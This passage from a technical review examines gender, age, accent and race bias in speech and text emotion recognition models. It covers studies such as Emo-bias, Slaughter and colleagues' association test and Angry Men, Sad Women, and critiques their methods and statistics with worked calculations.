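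Prevalence is a smaller problem here than in *Emo-bias*. Ogunnubi and colleagues describe the six emotions as balanced. That fits the emotions the actors were asked to portray, but most of the listeners' labels are neutral. With the requested emotions as labels, women and men have nearly the same mix, but the models then learn to predict what the actor intended instead of what listeners perceived.

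The way they divided the corpus is a more serious weakness. They randomly put 80 per cent of the clips in the training set and 20 per cent in the test set, keeping the proportions of emotions equal, and do not mention keeping each actor's clips in one set. CREMA-D has about 82 clips per actor, so a random split would put about 66 of an actor's clips in training and 16 in testing. Almost every test actor would also appear in the training set, speaking the same 12 sentences. The scores may partly reflect how consistently men and women repeated their own performances, and the gaps for unfamiliar speakers could be larger or smaller.

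The demographic traits also explain little of the error on individual clips. With the four traits alone, the second network predicted errors no better than always guessing the average. It did better only after Ogunnubi and colleagues gave it more than 50 numbers from the speech model.

The researchers tested the new measure on synthetic model outputs to which they had added known biases. Its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the strength of the dependence between trait and error. The best existing measure, the false positive rate gap, had a correlation of −0.79, so the new measure's advantage is small.

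### Gender or the individual voice

A speech model's accuracy can differ much more between individual speakers than between women and men. In *Dawn of the transformer era in speech emotion recognition*, Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned seven versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on MSP-Podcast to predict arousal, dominance and valence. They scored the models by the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when predictions equal the raters' scores and falls when predictions are scattered or consistently too high or low.

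Averaged over three corpora and all the scales, the coefficient was 0.007 to 0.029 higher for women in the seven pretrained models and 0.043 lower for women in a conventional network without pretraining. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in these averages. For valence on MSP-Podcast alone, the pretrained models' coefficients were 0.017 to 0.083 higher for women.

Wagner and colleagues then looked at the 19 speakers in the MSP-Podcast test set with more than 200 clips each. Every model had a low coefficient for at least one speaker on all three scales. On arousal and dominance, the same two speakers had low coefficients in every model. They concluded that the models are fair to women and men as groups but not to individual speakers. The ranking of speakers by difficulty was broadly similar across models, with rank correlations between pairs of models of 0.73 to 0.96 for arousal but as low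 as 0.33 for valence.

The coefficient depends on how much a speaker's emotions vary as well as on the size of the model's errors, so a low coefficient does not necessarily mean large errors. Suppose a model's errors have a variance of 0.25 and are unrelated to the true scores. If a speaker's true scores have a variance of 1, the coefficient is 2 / 2.25, or 0.89. If the speaker always sounds much the same and the variance is 0.1, the coefficient is 0.2 / 0.45, or 0.44. The same applies to groups, so a higher coefficient for women on valence could mean only that the women's clips range more widely from unpleasant to pleasant.

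The words people speak may also contribute to gaps in valence. When Wagner and colleagues had a synthetic voice read transcripts of the test clips, the models that had predicted valence well from the original recordings also did well on the synthetic ones, so they were relying partly on what people said. If the women and men in a podcast corpus discuss different subjects, a valence gap could come from the subjects rather than the voices. *Testing correctness fairness and robustness of speech emotion recognition* evaluated ten pretrained models and likewise found that high-scoring models may rely on shortcuts such as text sentiment. It also proposes a way to set thresholds for fairness tests from the dataset, so that auditors need not choose an arbitrary limit for an acceptable gap.

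Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025), in *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, measured how unequally models recognise different speakers' emotions with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 if a model recognises everyone's emotions equally well and 1 if it recognises only one speaker's. They trained 43 audio models and found an average Gini coefficient of 0.329 on MSP-Podcast, excluding models that did no better than chance, so the recall of two speakers picked at random differs, on average, by 66 per cent of the mean recall. Some of that difference is noise, because a speaker with only a few angry clips can have a very high or low recall for anger by luck.

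On MSP-Podcast, more accurate models tended to perform somewhat more equally across speakers (a rank correlation of −0.34). On FAU-AIBO, a corpus of German children's speech, the link between accuracy and equality was negligible, and larger models performed less equally. More accurate or larger models therefore do not reliably reduce inequality between speakers.

### Speech language models

Audio language models can label emotions without any training on an emotion corpus. A user gives the model a recording and a prompt listing the possible emotions, and the model answers in text. *Multiclass Fairness Analysis of Qwen2-Audio in Speech Emotion Recognition* (D'Asaro, Márquez Villacís and colleagues, 2026) compared four open audio language models and audited the best, Qwen2-Audio, on five corpora. Its macro-F1 ranged from 77 on CREMA-D to 28 on MELD.

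They report the parity gap, the true positive rate gap and the difference in overall accuracy, all in percentage points. The first two are averaged over emotions and pairs of groups.

| Trait and corpus | Parity gap | True positive rate gap | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, CREMA-D | 3.1 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| Gender, IEMOCAP | 9.8 | 9.9 | 14.5 |
| Gender, EmoV-DB | 4.9 | 7.4 | 37.0 |
| Gender, RAVDESS | 2.3 | 12.4 | 46.6 |
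| Gender, MELD | 4.9 | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| Age, CREMA-D | 1.9 | 5.0 | 15.6 |
| Ethnicity, CREMA-D | 2.0 | 6.5 | 8.2 |

D'Asaro and colleagues base their main conclusion, that Qwen2-Audio is unfair in overall accuracy, on the last column, where at least one figure is hard to believe. In RAVDESS, a corpus of 24 actors, the women and men recorded the same set of emotions. Each group's overall accuracy is therefore an average of its true positive rates, weighted by how common each emotion is. The accuracy gap cannot be much larger than the average true positive rate gap, which is 12.4 points, yet the table lists 46.6. A calculation mistake or test folds without one of the genders might explain this. The true positive rate gaps seem more reliable.

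Even these gaps may not be due to gender. An absolute gap is never negative, so chance differences between a few speakers always push it above 0. Suppose gender has no effect on recall but individual speakers vary. With three women and three men, as in MELD, a standard deviation of 15 points between speakers would be enough to produce an average gap of 9.9. With IEMOCAP's five women and five men, 20 points would be enough. Speakers could easily vary that much, so neither gap is good evidence of a gender difference.

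For CREMA-D and RAVDESS, the same calculation gives standard deviations of 47 and 38 points. These are implausibly large, so chance differences between speakers are a poor explanation if D'Asaro and colleagues pooled all the speakers. But they averaged their results over test folds, and if they calculated the gap within each fold, a CREMA-D fold with nine women and nine men would need a standard deviation of only 21 points. The ethnicity gap is even less certain because so few of the actors are Asian.

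Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared five speech language models in three languages in *ERM-MinMaxGAP*. They used MELD-ST, which pairs English clips from MELD with Japanese and German versions, and labelled the speakers' gender by checking the video, audio and cast lists. With speech alone, four of the five models had an average true positive rate gap between genders of 9 to 10 points. The fifth, Ultravox, had a gap of 2.8 points but was the least accurate, at 25 per cent.

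Adding a transcript usually improved recognition but did not consistently reduce the gender gaps. The average of four gap measures fell for three models and rose for the other two, including Ultravox, where it went from 1.9 to 4.9.

The English and Japanese sets have identical numbers of women's and men's clips, evidently because they contain the same lines with the same labels. The mix of emotions for each gender is therefore the same in both languages, so prevalence cannot explain why the gaps differ. With speech alone, Qwen2-Audio had an accuracy gap of 1.8 points in English and 7.2 in Japanese, while Kimi-Audio had 5.6 in English and 1.5 in Japanese. These differences could come from the models' command of each language or from the particular voices. The emotion labels also come from the English dataset, so they may not fit lines that a Japanese actor delivered differently.

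### Training against the largest gap

Pang and colleagues also propose a training method, which gives the paper its name. ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation, the ordinary practice of minimising the average error on the training data. To this they add a penalty for the difference between the model's average error on women and on men. They calculate this difference for each language, take the largest, Δ, and minimise

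L = L_ERM + λΔ²

The method uses the largest gap because an average could hide a big gap in one language. The weight λ starts at 0 so that the model first learns the task. At each evaluation, the method changes λ by 0.5 × (Δ − 0.02), where Δ is the gap on validation data, and keeps λ between 0 and 10. A gap of 0.10 would raise λ by 0.04, and a gap below 0.02 would lower it.

They applied the method to Qwen2-Audio and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and with fixed values of λ. These results are for speech alone across all three languages. Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each emotion, weighted by how common the emotion is.

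| Training | Weighted F1 | True positive rate gap | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.5 | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| Fixed λ of 1 | 32.7 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Fixed λ of 10 | 29.7 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive λ | 51.4 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model much more accurate but slightly widened the true positive rate gap. The adaptive penalty cut that gap by almost half and raised F1 further, but widened the accuracy gap. The fixed penalties achieved smaller true positive rate gaps by making the model worse than it was before any training, which again shows that the gap has to be judged together with accuracy.

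The gains are less convincing when the model also receives a transcript. The true positive rate gap fell from 9.5 points with ordinary fine-tuning to 7.1, but the average of the four gap measures rose from 3.4 to 3.5. In German, with speech alone, the accuracy gap was 9.2 points after the full method, up from 3.3 for the untrained model.

Pang and colleagues specify a single random seed, so it is unclear how much of these differences would remain in a second run. They also report results for a version that penalises Δ instead of Δ². For speech alone, all seven figures are identical for the two versions to two decimal places. This would be very unlikely for two separate training runs, so the table may list one run twice.

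Because the penalty compares errors on the training data, it can equalise the average error without equalising how often the model detects each emotion. MELD has few main speakers, so a smaller gap on it might not hold for other women and men.

### Accent, age and synthetic voices

With synthetic voices, researchers can control the mix of emotions and the number of speakers. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, used Google's Gemini speech generator to create 24 voices that combine two genders, three age bands and four accents (General American, Indian, Spanish and Mandarin). Each voice spoke the same 120 sentences in the same ten styles, including cheerful, sad, angry and bored, so a gap between groups cannot come from differences in subject matter or in how often each style occurs.

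Two commercial voice assistants were tested on four of the styles, and both were more accurate for female voices. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 recognised the style 71.4 per cent of the time in female voices and 65.2 per cent in male ones. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live recognised it 73.0 per cent of the time in female voices and 67.9 per cent in male ones.

It remains possible that the generator produces a more distinct "sad" or "angry" in a female voice, which would make female styles easier for any listener to recognise. OpenAI's model shows the gap too, so it does not arise only because a Google model was tested on speech from another Google product. But both models were tested on the same recordings, so a weakness in the male recordings would affect both. People checked 8 per cent of the clips and largely agreed on the styles, but settling the question would require comparing their accuracy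 for male and female voices.

Recordings of real people showed a similar gap. Using a simple classifier on top of WavLM, Shamsaie and Modarressi found a gender gap of 4.4 points in average recall on CREMA-D and 0.07 in the concordance coefficient for valence on MSP-Podcast. They reduced these gaps to 1.8 points and 0.03 by adding a layer trained to separate information about the voice from information about words and expression.

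There is much less evidence on accent and age. When answering questions about the sentences, the assistants were 5.7 and 4.8 points less accurate for Mandarin-accented voices than for General American ones, and their accuracy differed by 3.2 and 2.5 points between age groups. The paper doesn't report how well they recognised styles by accent or age. For emotion, the age results come from CREMA-D. Ogunnubi and colleagues found mostly larger errors for actors aged 20 to 35, and D'Asaro and colleagues measured a 5-point gap in true positive rate between age groups.

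Lin and colleagues list people with disabilities among those whom SER systems might fail, but none of the corpora in these audits identify speakers with a disability, such as a speech impairment, so nobody can calculate an accuracy gap for them.

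## Group associations inside pretrained speech models

Researchers can compare groups that the emotion corpora leave out by examining pretrained models before adapting them to emotion recognition. Slaughter, Greenberg and colleagues did this in *Pre-trained Speech Processing Models Contain Human-Like Biases* (2023) with their Speech Embedding Association Test, which measures whether a model represents one group's voices as more similar to pleasant speech than another group's.

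### How the association test works

The test uses four sets of recordings. Sets X and Y represent two groups, such as women and men, and sets A and B represent pleasant and unpleasant speech. For A and B, Slaughter and colleagues used recordings of six white American actors aged 19 to 21, who read neutral sentences in several moods. Ten listeners had rated the valence of each clip. Set A contains each actor's ten most pleasant clips and set B the ten least pleasant, so each set has 60 clips. Each actor contributed equally to both sets, so differences between the actors' voices can't explain the contrast between them.

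A pretrained model converts a recording into a series of vectors (lists of numbers) at each of its layers. The test averages the vectors over time within each layer and adds up the layers, which leaves one vector per recording, called its embedding. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Each group clip w then gets a score:

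s(w) = average cosine between w and the clips in A − average cosine between w and the clips in B

The effect size d compares the two groups:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s over all clips in X and Y

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Let A contain one pleasant clip at (1, 0) and B one unpleasant clip at (0, 1). A woman's clip at (4, 3) has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with them, so its score is their difference, 0.2. Another woman's clip at (1, 1) is equally close to both and scores 0. Two men's clips, at (1, 1) and (3, 4), score 0 and −0.2. The women's average is 0.1 and the men's is −0.1. The standard deviation of all four scores is 0.1633, so d is 0.2 / 0.1633, or about 1.22.

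By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Those thresholds come from a measure that divides the difference in means by the standard deviation within each group. Here the standard deviation is taken over both groups together, so it grows as the groups move apart, and d cannot exceed about 2 for groups of equal size.

### Sixteen models, six pairs of groups

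Slaughter and colleagues tested three models each from the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM families and seven from Whisper, a family trained on speech paired with transcripts. They chose six pairs of groups for which psychologists had found that people, on average, associate one group with pleasant things more than the other. A positive d means the speech model has the same association.

| Group with the pleasant association in people | Compared with | Recordings | Models with a positive d |
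|---|---|---|---|
| US-accented speakers | Korean-accented speakers | The same paragraph read aloud | 15 of 16 |
| Speakers aged 18 to 19 | Speakers aged 57 to 93 | The same paragraph read aloud | 15 of 16 |
| Women | Men | The same paragraph read aloud | 14 of 16 |
| European-Americans | African-Americans | Interviews | 14 of 16 |
| Speakers without dysarthria | Speakers with dysarthria | The same phrases read aloud | 14 of 16 |
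| Human voices | Synthetic voices | The same paragraph | 6 of 16 |

The paper uses dysarthria, a speech condition caused by muscle weakness, to represent disability in general. It reports 79 positive results among the 96 tests, although the rows add up to 78. Of the 96 tests, 63 were significant at the 1 per cent level, and 46 remained so after correction for multiple testing.

The result for race is the hardest to interpret. All the European-American speakers come from one corpus of interviews and all the African-American speakers from another, so a difference in microphones or rooms would look like a difference between races. Slaughter and colleagues matched the speakers' age and gender and the length of the clips. They also ran sentiment analysis on the transcripts and found almost no difference in how positive the words were. None of these checks controls for differences in how the recordings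 sound.

The results also depend on some choices in the procedure. Across 30 ways of condensing the layers and time steps into one embedding, the share of positive results ranged from 47 to 92 per cent. The average effect for accent reversed when the test used the clips from the original psychology experiment, which had one speaker per accent. Only two of the 16 models associated younger British speakers with pleasant speech more strongly than older ones, but that test had just 12 speakers per group and counted people as old from age 38.

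### Stereotype or acoustics

A positive d for women may reflect pitch rather than a stereotype the model absorbed. Cheerful speech tends to be higher in pitch than sad speech, and women's voices tend to be higher than men's. A model that represents pitch accurately could therefore place women's voices nearer to the pleasant clips without having learned anything about how women feel or how people regard them.

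Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models*, ran the test on both pretrained models and acoustic measurements that involve no training. For gender, d was 0.17 on the spectrogram and 0.50 on mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a compact summary of the sound spectrum, compared with 1.04 for the standard-sized version of HuBERT and 1.21 for that of wav2vec 2.0. The association also tended to strengthen as pretraining went on, and they conclude that pretrained models amplify social bias.

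Pretraining does seem to add to these associations, but the comparison has no neutral baseline. For age, the Fourier transform of the recordings gave a d of 0.39 in favour of younger speakers, while the spectrogram, which is computed from that transform, gave 0.32 in favour of older ones. Neither representation is learned, so rescaling the same sound can reverse the sign. One family of models also had markedly larger effects than the others at random initialisation. Part of d therefore comes from the architecture and the input format.

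### From association to predicted valence

Slaughter and colleagues then checked whether these associations appear in the predictions of SER models. They used all 1,800 clips by the six actors to train small models on top of each pretrained model to predict valence, then applied them to the group recordings. In 66 of the 96 tests (69 per cent), the group with the more pleasant association also received the higher average predicted valence.

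The 96 tests are not independent, because they come from 16 related models, many with the same training data, applied to the same six pairs of recordings. If they were independent, 66 matches would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The most cautious approach is to count one observation per pair. The average association and the average valence gap pointed the same way for five of the six pairs, all except human and synthetic voices. If each pair had an even chance of matching, at least five would match 11 per cent of the time.

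The figure is also weak evidence that a particular model's association causes its predictions. About 82 per cent of the associations were positive. If about 79 per cent of the valence gaps were also positive, pairing associations and gaps at random would produce matching signs in 69 per cent of tests.

Some agreement between s and the downstream models comes from the design. Cosine similarity is a dot product of vectors scaled to length 1, so s(w) is the dot product of the scaled clip with a fixed vector, the average pleasant clip minus the average unpleasant one. This makes s a crude valence predictor trained on 120 clips. The downstream models also consist of averages and linear steps, and their training data include the same 120 clips. Because the predictors are similar, their disagreement in 31 per cent of the tests is perhaps more surprising than their agreement.

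Nobody rated the valence of the group recordings, so the gaps can't be checked against true labels. Slaughter and colleagues treat any gap as bias because they matched the recordings, in most cases on the words as well. But speakers can deliver the same words differently. If the younger volunteers read the paragraph more brightly than the older ones, a higher predicted valence for the younger group would correctly predict what listeners hear.

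### Why *Emo-bias* found almost no link

In *Emo-bias*, Lin and colleagues applied the same test to their 15 pretrained models, for gender only. All 15 associated women more strongly than men with pleasant speech, with d between 0.29 and 1.77. For each adapted SER model, they then calculated how much higher F1 was for women on pleasant emotions and for men on unpleasant ones, and correlated this gap with d across the models. They concluded that bias in the pretrained model hardly carries over to emotion recognition, which contradicts Slaughter and colleagues.

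They calculated 48 correlations, using four sets of pleasant and unpleasant clips, two ways of combining layers and six emotion corpora. With 15 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.51 in absolute value to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Four of the 48 did, two positive and two negative. The sign depended largely on which clips represented pleasant and unpleasant speech. Of the 24 correlations that used Slaughter and colleagues' clips or clips from MSP-IMPROV, 20 were positive, compared with 5 of the 24 that used clips from MSP-Podcast or the Mandarin corpus NNIME.

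Both findings can hold because Slaughter and colleagues compared the directions of associations and gaps, while Lin and colleagues tested whether models with stronger associations also have larger gaps. Suppose three models have d values of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and their adapted versions rate women's valence higher than men's by 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. The association and the gap have the same direction in every model, but the correlation between their sizes is 0.

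The outcomes also differ, since one is predicted valence and the other is a measure of accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 200 clips from women, 100 of them happy. If it finds 80 of the happy clips and wrongly calls 20 others happy, its F1 for happiness is 0.80. If it shifts towards labelling women as happy, so that it finds 90 and wrongly adds 35, it calls 125 clips happy instead of 100, but its F1 for happiness is still 0.80. The F1 for the clips that are not happy falls from 0.80 to 0.74, so the measure reflects only part of the shift.

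Lin and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data also matters, because they trained each SER model on at least 4,000 clips instead of 1,800. This is plausible because a model trained on little data from six actors has to rely on the pretrained representation when it meets an unfamiliar voice, whereas a model trained on a larger corpus can learn that corpus's links between gender and emotion. The method of combining layers generally matters little. Adding layers and averaging them give identical cosines, and weighting the layers as the SER models do barely changed d, except for one version of wav2vec 2.0, where d rose from 0.29 to between 0.76 and 0.89.

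The safest reading for developers is that a small d is no reason to expect a small gender gap after adaptation. Neither study shows that an association in the pretrained model causes a gap downstream. Showing this would require changing the association and measuring the gap again.

### Speaker traits in emotion embeddings

The association test measures closeness to pleasant speech. A more common method, probing, tests whether a trait can be recovered from a model's embeddings. Researchers freeze the model and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the trait from those embeddings.

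*A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) probed 11 pretrained models and predicted gender with 97.5 to 100 per cent accuracy and emotion with 88.5 to 94 per cent. The emotion figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 84 per cent of the corpus is ordinary readings that its builders simply labelled neutral. The probes also identified individual speakers, with 99.5 per cent accuracy on test clips for one model. A probe can only identify speakers it was trained on, so the gender probes were also tested on voices from their training data.

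In *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect which groups speakers belonged to. The first probes did far better on the training speakers than on new ones because they had memorised each person's group. The team therefore added a second classifier to identify the speaker and trained the probe to make that classifier fail. The corrected probes could still detect gender, age, dialect and whether someone was a native speaker, but they barely detected ethnicity and did not consistently detect social class.

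Herron and colleagues also found that the traits a model retains depend on the task it is fine-tuned for. After fine-tuning for speech recognition, gender and age became much harder to detect in the later layers, while dialect and native-speaker status remained. Fine-tuning to identify speakers preserved gender and age instead. A trait that is easy to detect in a pretrained model may therefore be hard to detect after fine-tuning, or the reverse. Their study did not test fine-tuning for emotion.

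Models trained to recognise speakers also encode emotion. In *x-vectors meet emotions*, Pappagari, Wang and colleagues (2020) froze a network trained only to tell speakers apart and fitted a simple linear classifier for emotion on its embeddings, with no speaker in both training and test data. The weighted F1 was 59 on IEMOCAP, 57 on MSP-Podcast and 79 on CREMA-D, compared with 40, 50 and 73 for a network of the same design trained on the emotion data from scratch. Changes in emotion also made speakers harder to recognise. On CREMA-D, the error rate for deciding whether two clips came from the same person was 20 to 27 per cent when both had the same emotion and 28 to 35 per cent when they did not. *Emotional Styles Hide in Deep Speaker Embeddings* (2025) found that three off-the-shelf speaker models encode emotional style, which interferes with grouping clips by speaker.

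*Privacy versus Emotion Preservation Trade-offs in Emotion-Preserving Speaker Anonymization* (Cai, Li Xinyuan and colleagues, 2024) reports that a speaker recogniser trained on emotion embeddings alone was partly effective. The researchers also tried to disguise speakers while keeping their emotions. On the original recordings, a speaker recogniser had an error rate of 5 per cent and an emotion recogniser had an average recall of 70 per cent. Re-creating the speech with a random person's voice and style raised the speaker error to 48 per cent, close to guessing, but cut emotion recall to 34 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four emotions. Voice and emotion share features such as pitch, rhythm and loudness, so erasing one tends to damage the other.

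### Recoverable is not the same as used

A probe shows that a model's embeddings contain information about a trait, but the model's own classifier may not use it, as some of the X-ray models of Brown and colleagues made little use of age. Amnesic probing tests more directly whether the model uses a trait, by removing the trait from the embeddings and measuring how much the output changes.

Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, removed linearly detectable gender information from the embeddings at each layer of two speech recognisers. They shifted the embeddings by the smallest amount that made the women's and men's averages equal, so that no linear classifier could separate the two groups, then passed the altered embeddings to the next layer and repeated the process. The early layers reconstructed gender from traces that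 a linear method can't remove, but the last two layers could not.

| Word error rate (per cent) | Before erasing gender | After erasing gender |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, TIMIT | 23.96 | 24.18 |
| wav2vec 2.0, LibriSpeech | 2.76 | 2.77 |
| HuBERT, TIMIT | 19.23 | 21.57 |
| HuBERT, LibriSpeech | 2.07 | 2.90 |

Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect as slight. That fits wav2vec 2.0, which hardly changed even though gender had been easy to detect in it. But HuBERT made 40 per cent more errors on LibriSpeech, which is harder to call slight.

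Such changes are hard to interpret because erasure may leave residual information or affect other concepts, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. The output may stay the same because some information about the trait remains, or get worse because the method removed something else. This ambiguity is particularly serious for emotion, because erasing gender from an SER model would probably also remove some information about pitch. A drop in accuracy would therefore not show that the model had used gender as a shortcut.

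*SISER* (2026) trains an emotion model against a speaker-recognition classifier so that the embeddings reveal less about who is talking. Emotion accuracy rose when the opposing classifier was stronger. This suggests that speaker information had been hurting the model, though adversarial training can also help by preventing overfitting in general.

A score can identify a concept with perfect accuracy and still depend on an unrelated trait. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) illustrates this with two scores. Let T be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and let N be 1 or 0 for the unrelated trait. The scores T and T + 0.5 × N both rank every example with the concept above every example without it, but only the second changes when N changes.

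Klein found the same pattern in probes for language models. In a task that separates surgeons' biographies from nurses', 65 probes for one model were statistically as accurate as the best one. Swapping only the pronouns, first name and other gendered words in a biography moved their scores by 9 to 42 per cent of the distance between the two professions. The probes were trained on data in which gender matched the stereotype 90 per cent of the time, and the shift mostly disappeared when Klein balanced the data. The language model did not change, so the reliance on gender came from the probes' training data.

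## Tests of text models with names, pronouns and dialect

Text is easier to edit than a voice, so researchers can replace "this man" with "this woman", leave the rest alone, and see whether a model's emotion score changes. Klein tested probes this way with biographies of surgeons and nurses. Because the score should stay the same, the test needs no raters, and stereotyped labels cannot distort the result. However, it covers only the cues that researchers thought to swap. People also differ in how they write, and testing for that requires real texts and raters to label them.

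### Names in template sentences

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) introduced the best-known substitution test in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. They wrote 11 sentence templates, seven with an emotion word, such as "The conversation with ___ was heartbreaking", and four without, such as "I saw ___ in the market". They filled the gap with 40 first names (ten each for African American women, African American men, European American women and European American men) and with ten pairs of phrases such as "my sister" and "my brother". With 20 emotion words, this produced 8,640 sentences.

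Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran the test on 219 systems that 50 teams had entered in a contest to predict the strength of an emotion in tweets, on a scale from 0 to 1. The teams received the sentences as an extra test set and learned its purpose only after the contest. For each system, the researchers compared 1,584 pairs of scores for gender and 144 for race, and tested whether the average difference was significant. The table shows how many systems gave significantly higher scores to one group.

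| Predicted score | Systems | Higher for women | Higher for men | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence | 36 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 29 |

In line with a stereotype, most systems scored the same sentence as angrier, more fearful, sadder and less pleasant when it contained an African American name. The gender results were more mixed, and more systems gave higher anger scores to sentences about women than to sentences about men. The differences were small. In systems with a significant gender difference, the average change was at most 0.03, although a single pair of sentences could differ by as much as 0.34.

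Among the anger systems, those with no significant gender difference changed their scores by about 0.04 on the average pair, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for the others, so systems that passed the test were not necessarily fairer. The test detects only changes that mostly go in one direction. A system that raised half the pairs by 0.04 and lowered the other half by 0.04 would pass, while a system that scored women 0.002 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, would fail. Most of the systems that passed also did badly on real tweets, so their scores were probably noisy.

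Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested a baseline that learned only from single words in the contest's training tweets. Its scores differed by less than 0.002 on the race pairs, and the difference was in the opposite direction from most systems' on every score except joy. Many teams had added word lists and pretrained sentence representations, so the association between African American names and negative emotion probably came from those resources rather than the contest's tweets.

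The design limits what these results show about people. In three of the seven emotional templates, the person named is not the one feeling the emotion, as in "___ made me feel angry". None of the sentences has a known author, so the test measures how a model responds to a mention of a person, not to that person's writing. Names like "Latoya" and "Heather" also differ in how often they appear in training text, and perhaps in the age and class they suggest. Language models have since replaced most systems of this kind.

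### Named speakers in conversation datasets

A model can also learn to associate a name with particular emotions from a single dataset, if the name identifies a speaker. Conversation datasets built from television scripts usually attach the character's name to each line. Tu, Jing and colleagues (2023), in *A Training-Free Debiasing Framework with Counterfactual Reasoning for Conversational Emotion Detection*, examined EmoryNLP, which, like MELD, consists of dialogue from *Friends*. They found that the character Richard Burke's lines are very likely to be labelled "joyful", "neutral" or "peaceful" and unlikely to be labelled "mad". Models trained on such data also associate emotionless words such as "okay" and "really" with particular emotions, and they favour the most common label. In EmoryNLP's training set, 32.9 per cent of lines are neutral and 6.3 per cent are sad.

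Tu and colleagues remove these associations at prediction time, without retraining. They mask parts of the input so that the model's output reflects its bias, then subtract that output from the original one. In a simplified example, a model scores Richard's line 0.5 for "joyful" and 0.4 for "mad". When the input is masked to leave little besides the speaker, the scores are 0.4 and 0.1. Subtraction leaves 0.1 for "joyful" and 0.3 for "mad", so the prediction changes from "joyful" to "mad". Tu and colleagues report better generalisation and fairness on three datasets with several kinds of model.

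If a dataset's most cheerful character is a woman, a link between her name and joy contributes to a link between women and joy. Subtraction has the same drawback as ignoring base rates in the worked example. If a character really is cheerful, subtraction makes the model less accurate on that character's later lines, though more accurate on unfamiliar speakers.

### What a woman or a man would feel

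Researchers can ask large language models about groups directly. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told five models (GPT-4, Mistral-7b and three sizes of Llama 2) to take on the identity of a man or a woman and name the main emotion they would feel in a given event. The 7,586 events came from ISEAR, a survey in which about 3,000 people from 37 countries described situations that had made them feel one of seven emotions. With three wordings of the instruction for each gender, the models gave 227,580 answers, of which 212,936 were usable.

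| Emotion | Attributed to a man | Attributed to a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |

Every model showed a gender difference, but the size varied. The largest version of Llama 2 attributed anger to men 3,270 times and to women 645 times, while Mistral-7b had the smallest differences, followed by GPT-4. When a model attributed anger to a man, it attributed anger to a woman for the same event only 53 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it often attributed sadness, fear or hurt to her.

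These differences could be realistic, since women and men might react differently to the same event. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues checked this by making one model, Llama2-13b, choose among the seven emotions in the survey and comparing its answers with what the respondents had reported. In the role of a man, it recognised 93 per cent of the events that respondents had linked to anger, but only 51 per cent of its "anger" answers were correct. In the role of a woman, it recognised 49 per cent of these events, and 81 per cent of its "anger" answers were correct. The F1 scores for anger were close despite this difference, at 0.66 for the man's role and 0.61 for the woman's. For sadness, the model in the role of a woman recognised 98 per cent of the events, but only 46 per cent of its "sadness" answers were correct.

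One woman in the survey reported anger about a serious argument with "a dear person". Llama2-7b answered sadness when given the persona of a woman and anger when given the persona of a man. Such errors are good evidence that the model used a stereotype instead of the description. They are weaker evidence about how often women and men feel angry, because the survey asked for situations matching each of seven emotions, so the mix of emotions depends on the questionnaire.

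The instructions probably enlarged the effect. One was to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", and another was that it was critical to stay true to the role's characteristics. A model instructed to act like a man, with no other information about him, has little to go on except generalisations about men. *Angry Men, Sad Women* therefore shows that the models had learned the stereotypes, but it does not measure how much they use them when classifying what a person wrote. All five models are now several generations old.

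### Newer language models

Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, gave models a task closer to ordinary emotion recognition. They took 1,000 captions of photographs showing people in everyday situations and made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped. Six models then chose the person's likely emotions from a list of 26. The researchers tested whether each model predicted each emotion more often for one gender than the other.

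GPT-4o mini and Mistral each showed a significant difference for one emotion and LLaMA 3.3 for two, while GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLLaMA showed none. Herbert and colleagues conclude that most of the models are biased on at least one emotion, but the results don't support this. They ran 155 tests, and about eight should be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance alone. Only four were, and none would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

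The results do not prove that the models ignore gender either. The tests compare only totals, even though every caption appears in both versions. If a model adds "anger" to 50 captions when the woman in them is changed to a man and removes it from 50 others, the totals are identical, although 100 of the 1,000 answers depend on gender. Comparing the two versions of each caption would reveal this.

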